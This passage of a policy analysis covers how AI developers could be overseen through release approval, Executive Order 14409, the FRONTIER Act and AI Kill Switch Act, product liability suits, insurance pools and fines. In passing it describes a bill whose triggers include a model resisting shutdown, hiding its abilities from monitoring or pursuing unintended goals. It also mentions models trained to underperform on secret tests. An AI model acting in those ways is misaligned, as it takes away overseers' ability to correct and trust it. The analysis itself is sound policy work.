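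Ball also answers that voluntary oversight has to compete with ordinary law. A developer that finds every certified body too strict can decline to join and take its chances in court. That protects developers from bad overseers, but it doesn't protect the public from overly lenient ones, because developers will be happy to stay with them.

Gujarat's remedy was to take away the plants' choice of auditor. A regulatory market can't fully copy that without giving up the competition it is meant to create, but it could separate setting requirements from testing whether developers meet them. Developers would choose among private regulators that compete to design the best requirements. A public body would assign separate evaluators at random, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. Private regulators could still win clients by finding cheaper ways to make models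 safe, but they would find it harder to win them by overlooking bad test results.

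## Giving a public authority the power to stop a release

An evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous can warn the developer and sometimes the public, but can't keep the model off the market. If the developer wants to go ahead, only a government can stop the release. This power could considerably change the race between developers, because finishing first is worth less to a company that can't sell what it has built. But it would also give officials control over products that millions of people use to work, study and write.

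### Choices in designing the power

An authority can approve models before release or withdraw them afterwards. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. It can sell most household goods without approval, but the regulator orders a recall if they turn out to be dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration has both powers, since it certifies each new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground the type later. Anthropic modeled the federal law it proposed in June 2026 on aviation regulation.

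Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The aviation regulator relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, then had to ground it in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend on developers' expertise even more.

Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, as the Fable 5 order showed, but it does almost nothing about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It also hurts customers who rely on the model. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that Anthropic's customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. Requiring approval before release avoids such surprises but delays every model, including the safe ones.

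The law also has to settle who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its drug is safe and effective, and if the evidence is inconclusive, it can't sell the drug. Merger law puts the burden on the government. Large companies must notify it and wait, usually 30 days, but may then merge unless officials ask for more information or persuade a court to stop them. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so whoever bears the burden will often lose.

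Time limits protect developers from indefinite delay. De Mooy wants a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. A developer could exploit this rule by answering questions slowly, so the period should pause while officials wait for information they requested. De Mooy would also give developers written reasons, a stated way to get any restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. Written reasons also help the public, because developers need to know what fault officials found before they can fix it.

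Finally, a power to stop releases would still let a developer use a dangerous model inside the company, like the research prototype that helped attack Hugging Face. A power to restrict internal use would cover such a prototype, but officials could use it only if they knew the prototype existed.

### What a test's mistakes cost

Any authority will make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and the authority's test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the authority would stop 4 dangerous models and miss 1. It would also stop 9.5 of the 95 safe models, so about 70% of the models it stopped would be safe.

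Whether stopping 4 dangerous models justifies 9.5 false alarms depends on what the mistakes cost. If stopping a safe model costs society $200 million in lost benefits before the developer can clear it, the false alarms cost $1.9 billion in total. Stopping the 4 dangerous models is worth more than that if each would have done over $475 million of harm.

But requiring approval before release also delays every model while it is tested. At $50 million a model, the delays add $5 billion, bringing the total cost to $6.9 billion. Each dangerous model would now have to do about $1.7 billion of harm to justify the system. In this example, the delays cost far more than the false alarms, so a faster test would help more than a more accurate one.

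The authority could instead run the same test straight after a developer releases its model. Nobody would have to wait, but some of the harm would happen before the authority acted. The table assumes that withdrawal prevents half the harm and that withdrawing a safe model costs the same $200 million as blocking it.

| Harm each dangerous model would do | Net benefit of approval before release | Net benefit of withdrawal after release |
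|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | −$4.9 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $5 billion | $13.1 billion | $8.1 billion |

Approval becomes better than withdrawal when the harm per dangerous model exceeds $2.5 billion. For open-weight models, withdrawal prevents hardly any harm, so approval is the better choice once it is worth its cost, which happens when the harm per dangerous model reaches about $1.7 billion.

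If developers had to prove their models safe, the authority would stop more of the doubtful ones. It might then stop 95% of dangerous models, but also 30% of safe ones. On average, it would stop 0.75 more dangerous models and 19 more safe ones, at an extra cost of $3.8 billion. That is worthwhile only if each dangerous model would do more than about $5 billion of harm. A model that helps criminals steal from companies may not reach that figure, but one that helps someone start a pandemic would far exceed it. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on developers for the worst dangers and on the government for lesser ones.

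### What Executive Order 14409 says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a review of models before release but gives nobody the power to block a release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce two things.

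One was a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

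Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, though people often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer could finish its 30 days with the government and still wait weeks or months before releasing it to the public.

The benchmark covers hacking but not biological weapons. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the problem.

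The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This doesn't cancel powers that officials hold under other laws, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Developers don't have to submit a model, and the order gives those who do no right to a decision, a reason or an appeal.

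### How the government held back GPT-5.6

The government intervened in a release before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The company said this "short-term step" was the best route to a wider release within weeks, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026).

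On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The twelve-day delay was short and may have given the partners time to fix flaws that the model could find. But the government never published what it was looking for or what had satisfied it by 8 July. Other developers could learn from the episode that they should expect to hear from the White House, but they still wouldn't know how to make their models pass.

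Officials have also taken an interest in who gets early access. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose the partners for their most capable hacking models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. In August, De Mooy said that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

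### A framework that few people have read

The administration completed the framework on 1 August. Three days later it briefed a group of companies and told them it would not publish the document. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it.

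The limit on employees could slow a developer that wants to use its new model for research. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so a developer could already have used its model internally for months before submitting it.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The logic of the worked example points the other way, because review before release matters most for open-weight models. But the exclusion makes political sense, since a review that delayed only American open models could leave users with Chinese ones. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, made a similar complaint about American rules in general, writing that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog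 ourselves down".

Secrecy may also protect the largest developers from competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the briefings. A start-up about to build its first frontier model doesn't know how to prepare for the review, while its biggest rivals have been briefed on it. The start-up may also be less able to afford a delay. If a month's delay costs each company $50 million, that is 0.5% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year and 25% for one that takes in $200 million. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* adds that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it, which would also weaken security.

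Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the exact hacking tests, they could train their models to do badly on them, and an enemy could learn what the government is worried about. But officials can keep the tests secret and still publish who has to take them. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption long specified the key length that triggered controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

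In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes the review as a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

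### Is it licensing?

The White House says it doesn't approve releases. An official told CNBC that companies take part in testing by choice and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is formally correct, since no statute requires a developer to submit a model, and OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch.

Critics on both left and right call the arrangement licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public may use a model. It considers these steps together, though not individually, to amount to licensing, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

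The best test of whether a request is voluntary is what happens to a company that refuses, but no developer has openly refused since June, so the evidence is indirect. The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that his office had tools to use against companies that avoided voluntary review. That gives developers good reason to treat a request as an order, so the critics' description is fair, although OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns or wanted to help design the framework.

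In some respects, developers would be better off under a formal licensing system than under informal government requests. An applicant for a drug licence knows what it has to prove and can challenge a refusal in court. A company that receives an informal request may have no official decision to challenge, and if it complies, it can't easily claim that the government forced it to.

### The powers Congress could grant

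Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July would create formal powers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has the same computation threshold as California's SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding.

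The other bill, Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in the House, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents would include a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They would also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in losses.

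The table compares the bills with the safeguards that the Atlantic Council proposed after the Fable 5 order.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Atlantic Council proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must find | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | That an incident has occurred | Broad, ongoing harm, in writing |
| When the order expires | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, unless renewed on a fresh finding | No expiry date | After 30 days, unless new evidence justifies renewal |
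| What Congress receives | Each order, plus reports twice a year | A report on the incident and the order | The finding, within 48 hours |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Probably not, if the company offers the model to nobody else | No, it concerns widely used models |

All three rely on withdrawal or emergency restriction. None would make developers wait for approval, so the public would avoid the $5 billion cost of waiting in the worked example but would depend on officials noticing danger in time. The FRONTIER Act does the most to solve that problem, because government-licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers continuously and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act before a release, since the power covers development.

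The FRONTIER Act's weakness is its high threshold for action. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, observes that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. A developer would have to report any loss of control, even a harmless one, but the Secretary could restrict the model only if the incident pointed to an imminent catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness. It lets officials respond to a harmless loss of control, which may be the best warning they get, but they can't act on a dangerous ability until something has gone wrong. A law could combine the two by allowing mild restrictions after a loss of control and a full shutdown only when catastrophe is imminent.

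Lieu's bill already includes measures that could form such a scale. It tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to an earlier version. A hospital that uses a model to sort patient records could then keep using it while the developer switched off the model's hacking ability.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to stop a president from bypassing the hearing and the courts. But a future administration could cite the danger from foreign military intelligence instead, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, and argue that the limit doesn't apply.

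Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

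### Objections to giving anyone this power

Dean Ball, who has proposed a voluntary scheme for private oversight of developers, objects to how much government control over frontier models would cover and how much power it would concentrate. A drug regulator decides whether people may take one medicine for particular diseases, but an official who controls a general-purpose model affects everything people do with it, from writing software to arguing about politics. The official also gains influence over the company, which may give way on an unrelated matter to get its next model released.

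The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. In another example, from the Center for American Progress, the government could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that it has done so, but with a secret list and secret criteria, nobody outside could tell.

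Ball's objection is strongest against a broad power to approve every release and weaker against a narrow emergency power, especially since officials already restrict models without a statute. Officials could abuse their power even if Congress declines to act, but a statute requiring published findings and short time limits could reduce that danger. Those safeguards depend on judges being willing to question the government when it cites national security, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that some are not.

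The First Amendment sets further limits. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their rights to speak and to share and receive information. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

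How far the First Amendment's limits on licensing speech apply to AI models is unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption code violated the First Amendment, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision set no precedent. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers would be much easier to defend than one aimed at its opinions. If the rule did count as a licence to speak, though, the secret framework would have much the same faults as the encryption rules, and a law that put the burden on developers would be harder to defend than one that put it on the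 government.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also normally requires officials to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something valuable. In an emergency they can act first, as when health inspectors seize rotten food, but they must offer a fair hearing soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. Developers would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent, then a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and finally court review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit, but its model would stay off in the meantime unless the court intervened, and the order would have no expiry date.

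## Making developers pay for harm

The power to stop a release is useful only if officials notice the danger in time. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can work even if they don't, because a developer that expects to pay for injuries has its own reason to prevent them.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $30 million and cuts from 2% to 1% the chance that its model enables an attack on hospitals causing $5 billion of harm. The testing prevents $50 million of expected harm. A developer that never has to pay for such harm saves $30 million by skipping the tests, while one that has to pay for all of it ends up $20 million worse off on average.

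The effect depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. American judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, so skipping these tests would probably be negligent. Once the developer has run them, it owes nothing for the remaining 1% risk, even though that risk still amounts to $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would pay for that harm however careful it had been, so it would have to count the $50 million when deciding whether to release the model. Both rules can make companies more careful as they race, but strict liability can also give them a reason not to race.

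### What a claimant has to prove

If a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the hospital and the patient's family could sue the developer in several ways.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Why that is hard here |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury | There are few agreed standards of care, and a criminal carried out the attack |
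| Defective product design | The model is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the injury | A model may count as a service, and it has no fixed use to judge the design against |
| Failure to warn | The developer didn't warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The hospital wasn't using the model, and a warning wouldn't have stopped the criminal |
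| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon, stays very dangerous even when done carefully, and caused the injury | Courts have mostly kept this category for activities such as blasting |

US law is unsettled on whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability developed around goods such as cars and medicines, and usually doesn't cover services. OpenAI argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

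The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The judge did treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, but she was only deciding whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before trial.

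The hospital must next prove a defect. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, relies on two common tests. A design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced those dangers. With a car, an engineer can point to better brakes. The hospital's lawyers would need a design that refuses the criminal but still helps security staff who ask about the same flaw. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 shows how hard that is, since it also refused more harmless requests. Florida's complaint suggests leaving out the "harm-causing features" and keeping teams of safety researchers, which may be good management but isn't an alternative design.

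An alternative is easier to propose when the harm comes from the way a chatbot talks. Families suing OpenAI object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer can train a model to flatter people less and to stop encouraging someone who is planning suicide.

Causation is often the hardest step to prove. The family of Tiru Chabba, whom a gunman killed at Florida State University in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT told the accused man how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find on the internet (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). The company also argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

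A claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If five companies' models could all have helped the hospital's attacker, each company can argue that the attacker would simply have used another. A separate defence may apply even if the help was essential, because courts often excuse a defendant when somebody else's deliberate crime caused the injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. That defence is harder for OpenAI to use in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because its staff had flagged the shooter's account internally. The company did not alert the authorities, and Sam Altman later apologised.

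When an AI agent causes harm with no human criminal involved, the developer might argue that the agent acted autonomously. Since January 2026, developers in California can't use that defence to escape liability, although claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. If another company has fine-tuned the model, the developer and that company can still blame each other, and the claimant may not have the records to show who is right.

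### Europe's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles the first of these questions by treating software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still gave that date on 4 December.

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and that the developer is no less liable if a hacker exploits a vulnerability in the product. The rule on hackers could cover jailbreaks. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, courts will presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory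 safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A developer that ignores its duties under the AI Act might therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim, so the patient's family could sue but the hospital couldn't. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. Unless a country has narrowed the defence, a developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for models whose abilities surprise their developers.

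The directive will also take effect unevenly. By June 2026 ten member states had published draft laws and only Hungary had passed one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their main EU offices, had published no draft by 4 December. People generally can't sue a company under a directive until their country has written it into national law. Models released before the deadline stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

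A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the hospital. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, and businesses could have used it too. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid a wider turn against regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The hospital would have to rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law.

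The US Congress has bills that would expand developers' liability and others that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let injured people and governments sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with AI, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

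### The lawsuits so far

None of the leading American suits against a frontier developer had produced a verdict by early December 2026.

| Suit | Main allegation | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, San Francisco | ChatGPT encouraged suicide and delusions | Undecided |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan | OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss the amended claims |
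| Florida v. OpenAI | Deception, defective design, public nuisance | Request to restrict new models pending in mid-November |
| Eight other states v. OpenAI | False claims of safety, misuse of children's data | Filed 14 October |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Developing uncontrollable models is an unfair business practice | Filed 12 November |
| California v. OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack shows a public nuisance | Filed 16 November |
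| Oregon v. OpenAI | Endangering children and misleading parents | Filed 17 November |

The coordinated cases began with twelve suits, at least five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, brought one of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states also cite rogue agents, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests agents. But most of the claims concern what a chatbot told a vulnerable person, so they give developers good reason to fix that problem but much less reason to prevent a bioweapon.

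Social media cases suggest that such claims can succeed. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child, because there was evidence that Instagram's design features did harm regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety, which Florida and New Mexico rejected (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from many suits over what their users post. It should help AI developers less, because a chatbot writes its own answers. However, this also makes a chatbot's design harder to separate from its content, which could strengthen a developer's argument that the suit punishes speech.

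Some claimants want control over future models as well as money. On 28 September Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing any model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval" while the case continues. It also wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded that AI policy should apply to the whole industry. Three days before the request, it had announced that it had paused training its most capable models.

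OpenAI's answer is self-interested, but an order against it alone would indeed leave its rivals free to race. It would also make a single state judge responsible for something like release approval, without a technical staff or an agreed standard. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, but there is no accepted test for that. The nonprofits' suit addresses the race better because it would stop all five companies from developing anything more capable than their current best models, though it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The nonprofits would have to persuade a court to order this industry-wide halt largely because of disasters that haven't happened.

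### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a developer doesn't have. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If the developer can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is $0.2 billion a year. It would refuse to spend $0.5 billion a year on safeguards that removed the danger, even though they would prevent twice that much expected harm. It also has no financial reason to make a $100 billion disaster smaller unless it can bring the harm below $20 billion.

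**Compulsory insurance** could close this gap. If the developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year, plus the insurer's costs. The safeguards would then pay for themselves, as long as the insurer could see them and cut the premium in return. With a flat premium, the developer would have less reason to take care than with no insurance, because it would pay the same however careless it was. Insurers can be good inspectors. In the nineteenth century, for example, boiler insurers sent engineers to look for cracks. But they had many explosions to learn from, while AI insurers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

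Insurers are also unlikely to offer $100 billion of cover. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the harm in the example, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower.

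Insurers have meanwhile been withdrawing cover for ordinary AI risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses for general business policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Specialists sell cover for some of the excluded risks. Armilla, for example, offers cover through Lloyd's of London for losses and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than it should. That helps a business whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers, but it does not insure against a catastrophe.

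**An industry pool** could raise more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large American nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all reactor owners contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any costs above it.

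Five AI developers that could each pay $20 billion could cover the $100 billion disaster by pooling their money. But the pool would do more for victims than for safety. If each developer runs a 1% annual risk of causing such a disaster, each can expect to pay about $1 billion a year, $0.2 billion for each company's model. A developer that made its own model perfectly safe would still save only $0.2 billion, the same as without the pool. Its four rivals would save $0.8 billion between them, however, so they would have a reason to police it. Nuclear operators police each other through an inspection body they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An AI pool could strengthen the incentive for safety by charging riskier developers more. It should also collect much of the money in advance, because a disaster bad enough to empty the pool could make every AI company's share price collapse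 at once.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should award **punitive damages** when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk it took as well as the damage it did. Courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would also have courts treat the development of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applied.

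In the example, $0.8 billion of expected harm each year falls on people who cannot prevent it. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that costs $50 million. Punitive damages of $8 billion for each small accident would fill the gap, since 10% of $8 billion is $0.8 billion. The developer can afford that award and would then face the full $1 billion. If the chance of a small accident were below 4% a year, the award would have to exceed the $20 billion the developer owns, so punitive damages could no longer fill the gap.

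An $8 billion award would be 160 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the loss would satisfy the Constitution. An award of nine times the loss would be $450 million, which would add only $45 million a year to the developer's expected costs. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. Weil's proposal depends on judges following that reasoning, and they would probably be more willing to if a legislature had told them to.

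### Objections to relying on liability

Awards would be hard to predict. If a jury thought the yearly chance of disaster was 0.1% instead of 1%, Weil's formula would produce $0.8 billion instead of $8 billion, and experts can easily disagree by that much. Developers may respond by avoiding useful products as well as dangerous ones. But even inexact damages can improve on a system in which a developer pays for a fifth of the harm it risks. Ball's plan to protect developers from some lawsuits in return for private oversight would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also remove some of the payments that make developers careful.

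Courts are also slow. Florida sued on 1 June, and the parties spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case, until a federal judge sent it back to the state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In April, another federal judge ruled on a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but decided only that it could proceed alongside a separate suit over the mother's death (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Supporters of liability reply that the prospect of being held liable may lead a developer to improve a model years before any verdict. That is plausible for an established company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one that believes the race will be over in three years and that the winner will be able to pay any judgment.

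Lawsuits may discourage openness about risks, just as they may discourage incident reports. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon's complaint quotes Altman's worry that young people rely on ChatGPT too much. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI development ends in disaster (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). A cautious lawyer would tell both men to say less, and might tell their researchers to write less down. Negligence law partly counters this because it covers dangers that a company should have known about. The EU's presumption against developers that withhold evidence also partly counters it. Legislators could also stop claimants from using some internal safety research in court. Many American states do this for hospitals' reviews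 of their own mistakes, so that doctors will discuss those mistakes honestly.

A court can make a developer pay to rebuild a hospital's computer system, but no payment can compensate people killed in a pandemic. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks in advance, when smaller accidents happen. But a model that helps someone release a deadly virus may cause no smaller accidents first, so no one could sue the developer until it was too late. Only rules that apply before a model's release, with an authority able to enforce them, could make the developer deal with that danger in time.

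## Giving enforcers the powers, penalties and staff they need

In the race between companies A and B, a penalty of 2 stopped racing only if the regulator caught racers more than half the time. By the same arithmetic, a real fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the chance of punishment.

### Fines measured in minutes

California can fine a large frontier developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

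Suppose a developer of that size skips a required test and releases a model early, bringing forward a tenth of a month's revenue, or $0.57 billion. If one such breach in four ends in a fine, the fine has to exceed $0.57 billion ÷ 0.25, or about $2.3 billion.

Both assumptions are guesses. Revenue overstates the gain, because serving customers costs money and some would have paid a few days later anyway, but an early lead may win customers for years. California's fine would be too small even if the true gain were a hundredth of the assumed one, because an adequate fine would still have to exceed $23 million.

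| Law or bill | Maximum fine | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
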